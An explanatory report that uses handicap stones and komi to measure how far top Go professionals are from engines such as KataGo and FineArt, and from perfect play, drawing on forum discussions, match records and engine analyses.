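# Handicap stones between Go engines and professional players as a measure of headroom above human play

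## What is a handicap stone, and how many points is it worth?

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. When one player is clearly stronger, the weaker player takes Black and places extra stones, called handicap stones, on the board before White makes the first move. The number of handicap stones that gives both players an even chance of winning is the traditional measure of their difference in skill.

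In this report, a Go engine is a program that combines a neural network with a search through future moves. Google DeepMind's engine AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, and since then the best engines have been too strong for any professional to play on even terms. A 3–0 score doesn't show how large the gap is, because a somewhat stronger player and a vastly stronger one can both win every game. The old custom of giving handicap stones helps narrow it down. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked human player, took two stones against the engine KataGo, and how much we can learn from that match depends on what two stones are worth.

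Go involves no chance and no hidden information, so every position has a best result that a player can guarantee against any reply. Perfect play always secures that result, which makes it the ceiling on how well Go can be played, but what it looks like on the full board is unknown. Headroom is the room for improvement above the best humans. It consists of the distance from the best humans to the best engine and the distance from that engine to perfect play. Handicap games measure the first distance directly. The second has to be estimated in other ways because there is no perfect opponent to play against. Comparing the two distances requires a common unit, and the natural one in Go is the point.

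### Scoring, komi and ranks

Stones don't move once placed, but they can be captured and removed from the board. The empty points next to a connected group are its liberties, and a player who fills the last liberty captures the whole group. The opponent cannot capture a group that safely encloses two separate empty points, because filling one leaves the other open. Players therefore spend much of the game staking out regions where the opponent can no longer build such a group. Play stops when both players pass.

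Go has two common scoring methods. Under territory scoring, the custom in Japan and Korea, each player gets a point for every empty point they enclose and loses a point for every stone they lose. Under area scoring, the Chinese custom, each player gets a point for every empty point they enclose and every living stone they have on the board, and captured stones do not count. According to *Game Design Analysis*, an essay on standardising the rules, both methods probably descend from a simpler one that counted only the stones on the board. In an ordinary game the two margins differ by at most a point, because the players have put down equal numbers of stones or Black has put down one more.

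Black has an advantage from moving first, so White receives extra points, called komi. Komi is usually 6.5 or 7.5 points, and the half point prevents ties. An even game has normal komi and no handicap stones. The fair komi is the whole number of points that would produce a tie if both sides played perfectly, and the value of a handicap stone follows from it.

Amateur grades start at about 30 kyu for a beginner, count down to 1 kyu, and then count up from 1 dan. *Table*, a post by antti (2020) on the Nordic Go Dojo website, explains that one grade corresponds to one stone. A 1-dan amateur therefore gives a 3-kyu player three stones. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 dan to 9 dan, with steps much smaller than a stone.

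### How komi rose

Komi is an estimate of what the first move is worth, and players revised it upwards for a century. John Fairbairn, who works on the GoGoD database of historical games, described this history in nedpatrick's forum thread *When did 6.5 komi start?* (2011). Komi appeared in Japan around 1750, and professionals first used it in an individual game in 1907. Few doubted that Black had an advantage, but many players felt that Go with komi was not Go, and that a contest should run over a series of games with the players taking Black in turn. By 1949, when the Japanese professionals first wrote down their rules, opinion had long favoured 5 points. They chose 4.5 as a concession to the traditionalists, although amateurs usually played with 5.5. The Oza tournament moved to 5.5 in 1955 after its sponsors balloted the professionals, while the Honinbo tournament kept the smaller komi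 until 1975.

The evidence available at the time was contradictory. Fairbairn recalls that, with a komi of 4.5 points, Black was apparently winning almost nine in ten quick games but only one in three of the slow games in the Honinbo.

Korea began moving to a komi of 6.5 points in 1998, and China went to 7.5 in 2002. The directors of the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main professional association, voted for 6.5 in September 2002. Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2002* (2002) gives as the main reason that Black had won 51.86% of about 15,000 tournament games from 1996 to 2001. With so many games, that is more than four standard errors from an even split. The change brought results closer to even, as the directors wanted. By Fairbairn's figures, Black won 50.59% of 19,702 Japanese games from November 2002 to the end of 2007. In 2018, White won 50.48% of 4,208 games, according to Nihon Ki-in figures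 that sorin passed on in *The size of komi*. Neither of these later results is clearly different from an even split.

*PGD* (Gao, 2022) compiles 98,043 professional games played between 1950 and 2021 and compares Black's win rate at each komi with KataGo's prediction. Black won 55.5% of games at 4.5 points (KataGo predicted 64%), 53.2% at 5.5 points (56%), 50.4% at 6.5 points (48%) and 46.9% at 7.5 points (39%). The comparison is imperfect because the games at different komi come from different decades and countries, but both series cross 50% near 6.5 points. KataGo's predictions fall almost three times as steeply as the actual win rates. This would be expected if humans make more and larger mistakes than KataGo, because a single point of komi would then decide fewer of their games.

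### What engines estimate fair komi to be

The most careful engine estimate of fair komi comes from KataGo's author, David Wu, who posts as lightvector. In *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size* (lightvector, 2020), he ran KataGo's largest network of the time on empty boards of every size from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19 and recorded Black's win rate at each komi. On the full board under Japanese rules, Black's win rate was 56% at a komi of 5.5, 52% at 6, 49% at 6.5 and 45% at 7. The most balanced komi in practice is thus 6.5, though he leaves open whether the fair komi under perfect play would be 6 or 7. Under Chinese rules, Black's win rate was 56% at 6.5, 49% at 7 and 41% at 7.5, which points to a fair komi of 7.

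Komi jumps by two points under Chinese rules because Black's margin is almost always odd. Area scoring divides all 361 points on the board between the two sides, apart from rare stand-offs in which some points belong to nobody, and two whole numbers that add up to 361 differ by an odd number. Black can therefore lead by 5 or 7 points but hardly ever by 6, so a komi of 5.5 has the same effect as one of 6.5. China had to go straight from 5.5 to 7.5 to change any results. This also means that the choice of scoring method can decide a close game. In a table in the forum thread *A mysterious corner*, Black leads by 7 points under either count, wins by half a point against the Japanese komi and loses by half a point against the Chinese one.

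These are an engine's estimates and could be wrong by a point or two, but the professional results are consistent with them. Fair komi also barely changes with board size. It is about 6 under territory scoring and 7 under area scoring on the 9 by 9 board too, where the engines' play is much closer to perfect.

### From komi to the value of a stone

If the fair komi is k points, Black is k points ahead when moving first on an empty board. If Black passes, White has the move on an empty board and is k points ahead instead. Black therefore loses 2k points by passing, so one extra move at the start of the game is worth twice the fair komi, or 12 to 14 points.

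A position with n handicap stones and White to move is the same as one in which Black has moved n times while White passed n − 1 times. Black's first move brings the usual k points, and each of White's passes hands over about 2k more:

value of n stones = k + (n − 1) × 2k = (2n − 1)k

A "one-stone" handicap (n = 1) is worth only k, or half a move, because Black moves first and pays no komi. Two stones are worth 3k, three stones 5k and four stones 7k. At k = 6, the lower of the two candidates under territory scoring, those handicaps are worth 18, 30 and 42 points. At k = 7, the value under area scoring, they are worth 21, 35 and 49.

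Handicaps are therefore not additive. In an example from antti, A gives B one stone, B gives C one stone, and both pairs are then evenly matched. With a komi of 6.5, each gap is 6.5 points, so the gap between A and C is 13 points. By custom, A gives C two stones, which are worth 19.5 points, 6.5 more than C needs for an even game.

Press reports on the 2026 match fit the formula well. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, valued Shin's two stones at about 17 points. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), in the Hong Kong financial daily 信報, gave him a lead of 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning before the first move of the deciding game.

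The term "two stones" is inexact because it leaves out komi. Normally a player who takes stones pays none, or half a point to rule out ties. In a 2018 exhibition, the Chinese professional Li Qincheng took two stones against FineArt, an engine made by Tencent. In the forum thread *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (Uberdude, 2018), Fairbairn pointed out that Black also seemed to be paying the full 7.5 komi. If so, Li's head start at k = 7 was 21 − 7.5 = 13.5 points, which is about the value of one extra move and over a third less than two stones without komi. Anyone who compares handicap games from different years therefore needs to check the komi first.

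### Where the formula is only approximate

The 2k for a pass on the empty board is exact, by symmetry, but it is an assumption that every later extra move is worth the same. One can test this with KataGo by placing the handicap stones on the board, raising White's komi until the engine rates the game as even, and recording that komi. Two amateurs, antti and xela, did this independently, xela in a reply to gennan in another forum thread, *Fun with sanrensei*. These are hobbyists' measurements, though anyone with a good graphics card can repeat them.

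| Handicap stones | Formula, k = 6 | Formula, k = 7 | Balancing komi, xela replying to gennan | Balancing komi, antti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 | – |
| 2 | 18 | 21 | 22 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 | 37 | 35 |
| 4 | 42 | 49 | 53 | 51.5 |
| 5 | 54 | 63 | 63 | 64 |
| 9 | 102 | 119 | – | 122.5 |

With k = 7, the formula is never more than 4 points out. The fourth stone adds about 16 points in both series, more than the formula's 14. antti explains that against three stones, White has an obvious and valuable first move in the last empty corner, but the fourth stone takes that corner and leaves White with no urgent move. The fifth stone goes on the centre point, far from Black's other stones, and adds only 10 to 12.5 points. The centre stone is worth more in a nine-stone game because it has other Black stones nearby.

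The measured value of handicap stones depends heavily on the method. When xela took KataGo's expected score for two stones and no komi, it was 28.7 points. A komi of 29 should then have made the game even, but it left Black 7 points behind with a 31% chance of winning, and the komi that did make it even was 22. For antti, the first reading for two stones was too low, at 17.9 points compared with 21.5 after balancing. *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*, a collection of such readings, describes the same problem. A side that is far ahead can choose safe moves over profitable ones, so readings with and without komi need not differ by exactly the komi. In another thread, *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, lightvector agreed to train a new output for which a lead of 10 points would mean that changing komi by 10 points makes the game fair. By that definition, lightvector wrote,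 passing the first move should lose 13 to 15 points, which agrees with 2k.

Win rates can't replace points as a measure of a handicap, because above two stones they have little room to rise while the value in points keeps increasing. In xela's test, Black's chance of winning was 96.9% with two stones and no komi, 98.8% with three stones and 99.2% with four.

KataGo's readings also become less trustworthy as the handicap grows, since its training included few games with five stones or more, as a commenter on antti's table noted. Human estimates from before there were engines are therefore useful for large handicaps. Bill Spight, a veteran of these forums, reported in the thread with gennan that an analysis of handicap games between Japanese professionals in the 1970s had put each stone at a little under 14 points, in a nearly straight line up to nine stones. On that basis he had predicted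 that Japan would move to a komi of 6.5 by the year 2000, two years before it did. In a further thread, *How much points komi needs to be to make handicap games back to even?*, gennan fitted the engine's values with (n − 0.5) × 14 and a few months later with (n − 0.5) × 13, which is the formula above with k = 7 and k = 6.5. Other human estimates for nine stones were higher, at about 130 points from the British player Nick Wedd in 1991 and about 140 in a Japanese textbook of 1969. Those estimates imply a fair komi of around 8, which neither the engines nor the professional results support.

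The two formula columns in the table make territory and area scoring look further apart than they are. Under area scoring, each surviving handicap stone is a point for Black. In general, the area margin exceeds the territory margin by the number of extra stones Black has played, which is one or two in a two-stone game and three or four in a four-stone game. The formula gives differences of 3 and 7 because it rounds the fair komi under territory scoring down to a whole number. With KataGo's practical value of 6.5, two stones are worth 19.5 points and four are worth 45.5, so the differences from the area column shrink to 1.5 and 3.5, within the expected ranges. Some rulesets also give White a bonus for the handicap stones, which KataGo's rules page lists as an option. Two stones without komi are therefore worth 18 to 21 points, depending on the rules, and the variation comes mostly from how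 points are counted.

These figures describe the stones' value under near-perfect play. Two weak amateurs will each lose far more than 20 points through mistakes over a game, and the komi that evens out their two-stone games may be quite different. The conversion is more meaningful between a top professional and an engine. A professional who breaks even with two stones loses roughly 18 to 21 more points through mistakes than the engine does over the whole game.

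### Points and stones on a small board

A handicap can consist of points alone: leave the board empty and change the komi. The two kinds of handicap behave differently, and the clearest experiments on this come from the 9 by 9 board. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, built an engine for the purpose. Engines of the AlphaGo type learn to estimate one number, the chance of winning at a fixed komi. When that chance is close to 0 or 1, good and bad moves look alike to the engine, and it plays carelessly. SAI's network instead learns two numbers for each position, α and β, and from them computes the chance of winning with x bonus points:

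chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the expected lead in points, and β sets how sharply the chance changes around that lead. Both of the team's training runs arrived at a fair komi of 7 for the empty board under area scoring, although they preferred different opening moves. KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries*, based on a much deeper study of the small board, also puts Black 7 points ahead before komi.

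Morandin and colleagues then matched three of their strongest networks against weaker ones, including one they judged stronger than a strong amateur but below professional level. The engine examined 1,000 positions, called visits, before choosing each move. With a komi of 7.5, the strong networks won 97% of their games against this opponent. Playing White, they still won 96.5% at a komi of 3.5 and 79% at 1.5. At 0.5 the games were about even, so the gap between the two levels was 6 or 7 points.

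The same opponent next received two stones, again with a komi of 0.5, and the strong networks won only one of all those games. The experimenters then raised the komi to make the games even. White still won only occasionally at 6.5, and the balance came at about 10.5. Together, the two balance points value the two-stone position at very roughly 17 points. The formula's 21 is too high on this board, presumably because so little empty space is left for the second stone to affect. Even so, the step from no komi to two stones was about ten points, which was more than the whole difference in skill between the players.

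The strong networks' results also depended on how they played from behind. When they gave two stones with a komi of 6.5, two of the three won fewer than 5% of their games. After the researchers changed a setting so that the engine overrated its own position, those two won 12% and 22.5%. The change added no knowledge of Go and only kept the engine from evaluating the game as lost. So the number of stones an engine can give depends partly on how well its makers have prepared it for bad positions, and a poorly prepared engine will look closer to human level than it is.

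In May 2019, SAI won all three of its even games against Hayashi Kozo, a Japanese professional 6-dan, so the size of the gap between them is unknown. In a second match that month, against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur with a rating comparable to a professional's, the organisers made the komi 2 points worse for SAI after each of its wins. Playing White, SAI won at 7.5, 5.5 and 3.5, and lost at 1.5. It then played Black with the same 6-point penalty, a komi of 13.5, and won by 1.5 points. Morandin and colleagues put the difference between the two players at 4 to 6 points. Five games is a small sample, but a series with handicap stones could not have given such a precise estimate, because the smallest stone handicap, Black without komi, is worth 7 points.

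Differences in skill are larger on the full board, and handicap stones measure them better there, but each stone is still a large step. Going from two stones to three adds 12 to 14 points to the handicap. If a professional loses most games with two stones and wins most with three, the skill gap could be anywhere from about 18 to 35 points, depending on the rules, and only adjusting komi can narrow that range.

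## How far from perfect play did professionals think they were?

Professionals used handicap stones to describe their distance from perfect play long before any engine was strong enough to give them a handicap. They imagined an opponent who never makes a mistake, the God of Go, and asked how many stones a top player would need for an even chance against him. The traditional name for the highest professional rank, 9-dan, encouraged the comparison, since 入神 means someone who has entered the realm of the gods. Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods*, written by an amateur who followed Lee Sedol's 2016 match from Seoul, recalls that most 9-dans sincerely believed they could compete with God if they had a handicap.

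The best-known answers run from two stones to four, and most of them are hard to pin to a person or a date.

### Who said what

The estimate attributed to named players is two stones. Go Magic calls it the general consensus among professionals and credits it to Go Seigen, the dominant player of the mid-twentieth century, and to Lee Sedol, but gives no interview, book or year for either. Go Seigen died in 2014, so he would have made any such estimate before AlphaGo.

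The common saying is three stones, but its author is unknown. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005) discusses a passage from *EZ-GO*, a book by the American Go programmer Bruce Wilcox. Wilcox wrote that most estimates place God three ranks above top professionals, and that one professional reportedly wouldn't bet his life against God without four stones. He was writing for amateurs, whose ranks are a stone apart, so "three ranks" means three stones. Both the three-stone and four-stone versions were therefore in circulation by 2005, but Wilcox didn't say who either came from.

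A short search in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese found no estimate from Cho Chikun, Rin Kaiho, Otake Hideo or Kobayashi Koichi, four of the leading players in Japan in the later twentieth century. Any of them may still have given one in a magazine or book of the time.

According to Huang and Liu's *Think like a go player!* (2017), Fujisawa Shuko, also known as Fujisawa Hideyuki, once remarked that if there were 100 ways of playing Go, he knew only about seven. They give no date or source for the remark, but it can be no later than 8 May 2009, when he died, according to Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2009* (2009).

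The stone estimates convert into points with the formula (2n − 1)k, where k is the fair komi of 6 or 7 points:

| Estimate | Attributed to | Source | Value in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stones | Go Seigen, Lee Sedol | Go Magic, without a date | 18–21 |
| Three stones | "Most estimates" | Wilcox, quoted by 2005 | 30–35 |
| Four stones, with a life at stake | An unnamed professional | Wilcox, quoted by 2005 | 42–49 |
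| "About seven" in 100 | Fujisawa Shuko | Huang and Liu, without a date | No conversion |

The Japanese analysis of handicap games from the 1970s shows that players of the time would have arrived at similar values. Fujisawa's remark can't be converted into points, because two players who each know seven out of a hundred things about Go could lose very different numbers of points in a game, depending on how much the other ninety-three are worth.

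The four-stone answer may be consistent with the other two, because a player betting his life would want better than even odds. BobMyers understood the American Go Association's rating system to assume that a player one stone stronger wins 83% of even games and a player two stones stronger wins 97%. On those assumptions, a professional who wants four stones before betting his life might think the true gap is three stones and accept an 83% chance of survival, or think it is two and insist on 97%.

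### What the estimates could rest on

None of these sources explains how a professional arrived at a number. But professionals had some relevant experience, including the handicaps they gave each other. A Dutch 4-dan amateur explains in the forum thread *About Go Seigen* (2012) that in Go Seigen's time a professional rank was worth about a third of a stone. Because ranks differed by fractions of a stone, players varied the handicap over a match. The weaker player took Black in two games out of three against an opponent one rank higher, and in every game against an opponent two ranks higher.

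If every three further ranks add a stone, a professional 1-dan takes three stones from a 9-dan. By the common saying, God would then be about as far above the best professionals as they were above the newest ones. Three stones was the largest gap that professionals knew from games among themselves, which may be why it seemed a natural answer, although nobody is on record as having reasoned this way. But the professional scale doesn't measure how much room there is above its top rank.

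Fairbairn notes in *O Meien on AlphaGo* that professionals often judge who is ahead by keeping a mental list of bad moves and putting a value on each. A player could estimate his distance from perfect play more directly by adding up his own errors in this way over many games. If he plays 120 moves in a game, a gap of three stones comes to an average loss of a little over a quarter of a point per move. Most of that could come from half a dozen mistakes of five points each.

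BobMyers used win rates to try to convert professionals' mistakes into stones. Commentaries on professional games often say that the loser missed a winning move. If this is true of half of all lost games, a player with the commentators' collective insight would win those games as well as the half he already wins, for a total of 75%. If being one stone stronger means winning 83% of even games, professional analysis is nearly one stone stronger than professional play. BobMyers then asked how many times larger the advantage of God, a perfect player, would be. If it is four times larger, God is four stones stronger than the professionals.

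A day later he repeated the calculation with different win rates, 67% for one stone and 83% for two. This time analysis came out 1.5 stones better than play, and multiplying by three put God 4.5 stones better, or about 60 points.

Other contributors objected to both inputs. Dave Sigaty, who had watched professional commentaries on Japanese television for a year and a half, did not believe that the commentators found a clear win in half of the lost games. He said they found improvements, but the winner could also have improved earlier, and the loser before that, back to the first move. Alex Weldon thought 83% was far too high for a difference of one rank and pointed to amateur results of around 65%.

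On the second point, professional results support BobMyers's first version. In Gao's collection of professional games, each extra point of komi lowered Black's win rate by almost three percentage points. If that rate is extended along the usual S-shaped curve, a rough estimate is that a player who wins 75% of even games is nearly 10 points better than the opponent, or about three quarters of a stone. Three or four times that is 29 to 38 points, which is close to the traditional three stones, but the result depends entirely on the multiplier, which is a pure guess.

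Any method that starts from known mistakes also leaves out mistakes nobody has noticed. Bill Spight described how, in professional games, one player makes a mistake and the opponent immediately makes a compensating one, because both share assumptions about which moves to consider and how to judge the result. Commentators who learned from the same teachers and books will miss these mistakes too.

O Meien, a winner of several Japanese titles who attended the first game between Lee and AlphaGo, gives an example of a good move that looks wrong. At move 80 AlphaGo left one of Lee's threats unanswered and added a solid defensive stone elsewhere. O was astonished and said that virtually no human would play there. As Fairbairn retells it, the stone prepared an attack that came at move 102, and AlphaGo had been analysing that attack since well before move 80, according to its log. A professional listing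 the errors in the game might well have included move 80.

Professionals can miss errors even when they have plenty of time. In 1982 Fujisawa published a solution to a famously difficult whole-board problem from an eighteenth-century Japanese collection. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *The Evolution of Professionals' Knowledge* (2015) argues that two later books, from 1988 and 2010, left some of the known faults in his solution uncorrected and introduced new ones. Fujisawa had no clock and only one position to study. If he still made errors, a review of an ordinary game will miss some too, so an estimate based on such reviews is more likely to be too low than too high.

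### Were the openings nearly settled?

Someone who believes that professionals already play the opening almost perfectly will look for lost points only later in the game, and so will estimate a smaller handicap. It is unclear how widely professionals held this belief, and they had reason to doubt it, because a generation of professionals had evidently misjudged some of the first few moves of the game. In the 1930s Go Seigen and his rival Kitani Minoru introduced a style called *shin fuseki*, or "new opening". GoBase's *Go Seigen and Pieter Mioch* explains that first moves on the 4-4 points near the corners and on the centre point already existed, but that Go Seigen made them standard.

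Komi is another indication. In 1949 Japanese professionals generally favoured 5 points, while the fair value according to current engines is 6 or 7. The difference is small, but it concerns the first move, which professionals had played more often than any other.

Engines then changed the openings again. According to Spight in 2019, engines invade corners early at the 3-3 point and value corners more and sides less than humans had. They also make less use of the pincer, a move that attacks a stone from the side and prevents it from extending. Spight thought humans could easily learn nearly all of this. The Chinese champion Nie Weiping, a leading player of the 1980s, said in 2024 that players must accept that AI had overturned earlier Go theory (Xinmin Weekly, 2026). These accounts don't show how many points the old openings were losing, and a count of the moves that engines rate poorly can't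 show it either.

### What professionals said after AlphaGo

Shortly before the 2016 match, professionals had to judge AlphaGo by the games in which it had beaten the European champion Fan Hui, a professional 2-dan, in 2015. According to Go Magic, professionals who reviewed those games rated the engine at about 5-dan, and they and Lee thought it would need at least two stones against him. That put AlphaGo at least as far below Lee as they put God above him. Go Magic treats a rank as a full stone, but on the older professional scale the four ranks from 5-dan to 9-dan are worth not much more than one stone. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, admits that he expected an easy victory and underestimated AlphaGo.

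He lost 4–1. The engine had improved since the games with Fan, so the result doesn't show exactly how wrong the professionals' reading of those games was. But they had judged the engine by reviewing moves and comparing ranks, the same methods an estimate of the distance to God would have relied on, and here they had an actual record to work from.

The first reactions included no numbers. After the match, Nie said that all the human masters together could no longer beat the computer, which implies that even pooling human knowledge would not close the gap. BobMyers had put the value of such pooling at one stone or a little more.

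In May 2017, the month of his own 3–0 defeat, Ke Jie told a news conference that he knew only about 2% of Go. Both this figure and Fujisawa's seven in a hundred were expressions of humility, and neither man could measure how much there was to know, so Ke's lower figure does not show that professionals had revised their estimate downward.

Ke gave an estimate in stones eight months later. On 17 January 2018, FineArt gave him two stones and beat him in 77 moves. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones* reports that Ke conceded FineArt was as strong as he was even when it gave him two stones. A two-stone handicap is worth 18 to 21 points, or about 13.5 if Ke gave full komi, as Li Qincheng apparently did against the same engine that year.

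Ke's statement about the engine also has a consequence for the older sayings. Anyone who agreed with Ke and still thought that two stones were enough against God had to conclude that FineArt was already close to perfect. The alternative was to conclude that professionals would need more than two stones against God. The federation leaned toward the first view and wrote that Go AI was perhaps getting close to the God of Go.

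In August 2019, Sorin (2019), in *3 stones handicap against AI*, pointed to a Reddit post about Shin Jinseo's view that top professionals would never need four stones from an AI. The report is second-hand, and the forum discussion does not quote Shin. Sigaty read "never" as a claim about the limits of Go itself, since it covers every future engine, and he suspected that Shin was too optimistic about human players. Mike Novack thought that people might be misunderstanding the claim. If the best professionals are three stones from perfect play, no engine can ever give them four.

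Another contributor, moha, thought three stones was an underestimate because strong engines were already giving two and still improving. He also pointed out that four stones with komi amount to only three stones of difference in strength. The size of Shin's limit therefore depends on komi, since four stones are worth 42 to 49 points without it and about 36 to 42 with it.

Uberdude guessed that professionals were "4 stones from God and 6 stones from the Devil". His Devil was an engine trained on professionals' typical mistakes, which would overplay wherever they couldn't punish it. Such an engine could give more stones than a perfect player who plays as if every reply will be perfect, and in that case Shin's limit would not follow from the distance to perfect play. moha doubted that trickery was worth two stones at professional level.

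Spight predicted that professionals fifty years later would be two or three stones stronger than those of 2019. If he is right, the professionals of 2019 were at least two or three stones, or roughly 25 to 40 points, from perfect play. moha was sceptical of this too, because he thought that reading ahead decides almost every top-level game and that humans can't read much further than they already do.

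Lee raised a different doubt in December 2019, after losing a handicap game to the Korean engine HanDol. According to a contributor to *Lee Sedol v HanDol* (2019), Lee said in an interview that he found it hard to acknowledge that HanDol was that strong at handicap Go. SAI had shown a similar weakness on the small board when it played from behind.

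## How many stones did engines give professionals before 2026?

Until 2016, programs received handicap stones from professionals rather than giving them. In 2008 MoGo beat a professional on the full board with nine stones, and Crazy Stone soon did so with eight. On 17 March 2012 the program Zen, running on four PCs, played two games in Tokyo against Takemiya Masaki, a Japanese 9-dan. The organisers planned to start at five stones and move the handicap up or down by one after the first game, according to *Takemiya versus Zen19 on March 17*. Zen won by 11 points with five stones and then by 20 points with four, as American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012) reported.

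From 2013 the University of Electro-Communications, near Tokyo, matched the two best programs from its yearly tournament against a senior professional. Each side had 30 minutes and then 30 seconds per move. *Densei matches*, a results page at the Dutch research institute CWI, lists the games, which follow the two from 2012 in this table:

| Date | Professional | Program | Stones taken by the program | Winner |
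|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Takemiya Masaki | Zen | 5 | Zen by 11 |
| March 2012 | Takemiya Masaki | Zen | 4 | Zen by 20 |
| March 2013 | Ishida Yoshio | Zen | 4 | Ishida |
| March 2013 | Ishida Yoshio | Crazy Stone | 4 | Crazy Stone by 2.5 |
| March 2014 | Yoda Norimoto | Crazy Stone | 4 | Crazy Stone by 2.5 |
| March 2014 | Yoda Norimoto | Zen | 4 | Yoda |
| March 2015 | Cho Chikun | DolBaram | 4 | DolBaram |
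| March 2015 | Cho Chikun | Crazy Stone | 3 | Cho |
| March 2016 | Kobayashi Koichi | DarkForest | 3 | Kobayashi |
| March 2016 | Kobayashi Koichi | Zen | 3 | Zen by 4.5 |

Other reports differ in small ways. The Japanese press reported that Ishida lost by 3.5 points (translated in Cook, 2013), and John Power names Zen as the program that lost to Cho with three stones.

The programs won four of the six games with four stones and one of the three with three stones, so they were probably between three and four stones weaker than these opponents. Most of the opponents were past their peak, so the gap would have been larger against the best active players. Ishida, for example, was 64 and had last held the Honinbo title in 1975. After his loss, he rated the program at amateur 6-dan.

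The gap between engines and professionals closed quickly. In March 2016, eight days after AlphaGo won its match against Lee Sedol without a handicap, Kobayashi was still giving Zen three stones. That June, Zen took two stones and beat Takemiya Yoko, a 6-dan professional and Masaki's son. In *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, Uberdude called this a first for a commercially available program. The university's last match, in March 2017, used no handicap, and Fine Art and Zen's successor DeepZenGo both beat Ichiriki Ryo, a 7-dan.

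### Why even games stopped being informative

Games without handicap stones measure a gap in strength well only while both sides win some of them. For Fine Art, that period was short. *Ke Jie vs Fine Art* (Amtiskaw, 2017) collected 21 online games between the two from early 2017 and found that Ke won most of the first games and lost most of the last.

Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, a new version of AlphaGo called Master won all 60 of its online games against many of the world's leading players, including Ke (Fortune, 2017). In 2018, Facebook's ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against professionals. In January 2019, HanDol, built by the Korean company NHN, beat five top Korean professionals in a row. The fifth, Shin Jinseo, then 18, told reporters there had been "a big difference in judgment" (Aju News).

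A losing streak puts only an upper limit on a professional's chance of winning. If the true chance of winning each game is p, the probability of losing all n games is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common convention is to reject any value of p for which this probability is below one in forty. By that standard, 60 straight losses rule out a true rate above about 6%, while 20 rule out only rates above about 17%.

On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, Master was at least 480 points stronger than its opponents, and ELF OpenGo at least 280. Neither streak gives an upper limit. An engine 1,200 points stronger than Master's opponents would also have won about 60 out of 60 games, as would an engine that never made a mistake. The opponents also had little time to think, with 20 or 30 seconds per move in most games.

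Margins of victory don't show how many stones these engines could have given. Master won two of its 60 games by half a point, and AlphaGo won its first official game against Ke in May 2017 by the same margin, but both engines chose moves to win, regardless of the margin. This can make the final margin smaller, as in Crazy Stone's 2014 game against Yoda. Crazy Stone led by 10 points on the board with three small moves left, according to *Densei-sen, Chofu, Japan 2014*. It then gave back 7 points by playing inside its own territory, and won by 2.5 after a komi of 0.5.

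An engine's lead is slightly easier to estimate when it loses a few games. Golaxy, an engine from Beijing, won 28 of 30 games against top-ranked players in April 2018 before also beating Ke, according to Sixth Tone's *Top Go Player Ke Jie Loses to Made-in-China AI* (2018). Two human wins in 30 games are consistent with a true human win rate of about 1% to 22%, or an engine lead of 220 to 840 Elo points. Handicap games bring the win rate closer to 50%, where each game gives more information.

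### Fine Art's handicap games

Fine Art's first handicap games were mostly against strong amateurs. By July 2017 it had several accounts on Fox, a Chinese Go server, that gave two to four stones to players ranked 9-dan there. event_horizon (2017), in *FineArt playing on Fox with 2-4 Handicaps against 9d players*, found a few professionals among these players, mostly inactive or low-rated.

That autumn pookpooi tallied 250 more of these games by hand and posted the results in kris's (2017) thread, *FineArt on FoxGo server (almost) unbeatable*. Fine Art won 78% of 100 games when giving two stones, 65% of 100 when giving three, and 44% of 50 when giving four. Players usually had 20 to 60 minutes, followed by several periods of 60 seconds.

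The forum regular sorin objected to counting the losses with four stones as losses by professionals. He said that many 9-dan accounts on Fox belong to players who would be 5- or 6-dan amateurs in Europe. According to sorin, Andy Liu, an American 1-dan professional, said he consistently lost to Fine Art with two stones and consistently won with three. That would put the engine between two and three stones above Liu. But in *19th Nongshim Cup*, Uberdude pointed out that Lee Sedol had once beaten Liu and other Western professionals while giving them two stones. Nobody knew whether Lee could also give three, so Liu's results don't show that Fine Art was stronger than a top human.

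The best evidence from this period is from January 2018. The International Go Federation reports that Tencent upgraded Fine Art on 10 January, and that by the time of Ke's 77-move loss on the 17th it had played 34 games against professionals, all with two stones, and won 30. The federation doesn't mention komi. A contributor to Hane's later thread, *Golaxy vs Top Players 30 Handicap Games*, recalled it as 0.5. If that is right, the professionals had nearly the full value of two stones, 17.5 to 20.5 points.

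The professionals won 4 of the 34 games, or 12%. By the method used for the streaks, a professional's true win rate with two stones against this engine could have been anywhere from about 3% to 27%. At a true rate of 27%, the professionals would have won four games or fewer about one time in forty, and at 3%, they would have won four or more about as often.

Even that range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 34 games as independent and the opponents as equally strong. If a few players played most of the games, the sample is effectively smaller. The federation names only one opponent, Ke.

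A 12% win rate shows that two stones were too few. Estimating how many would have been enough requires knowing how much each extra point raises the win rate. If a point of komi adds almost three percentage points near 50%, as in Gao's professional games, and win rate follows an S-shaped curve, a player who wins 12% of games is about 17 points short of an even match. Each point should count for more against an engine, which makes smaller mistakes, so the shortfall might be only 12 points. Adding the head start from the two stones gives a total gap of 30 to 38 points, or about three stones. The small sample alone widens this range to roughly 24 to 50 points, or from about two and a half stones to more than four.

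This estimate is crude and applies to online games. Uberdude suspected that a top professional playing for a large prize in a serious tournament would be harder to beat than the average professional on Fox.

### Golaxy without komi, and the slow games

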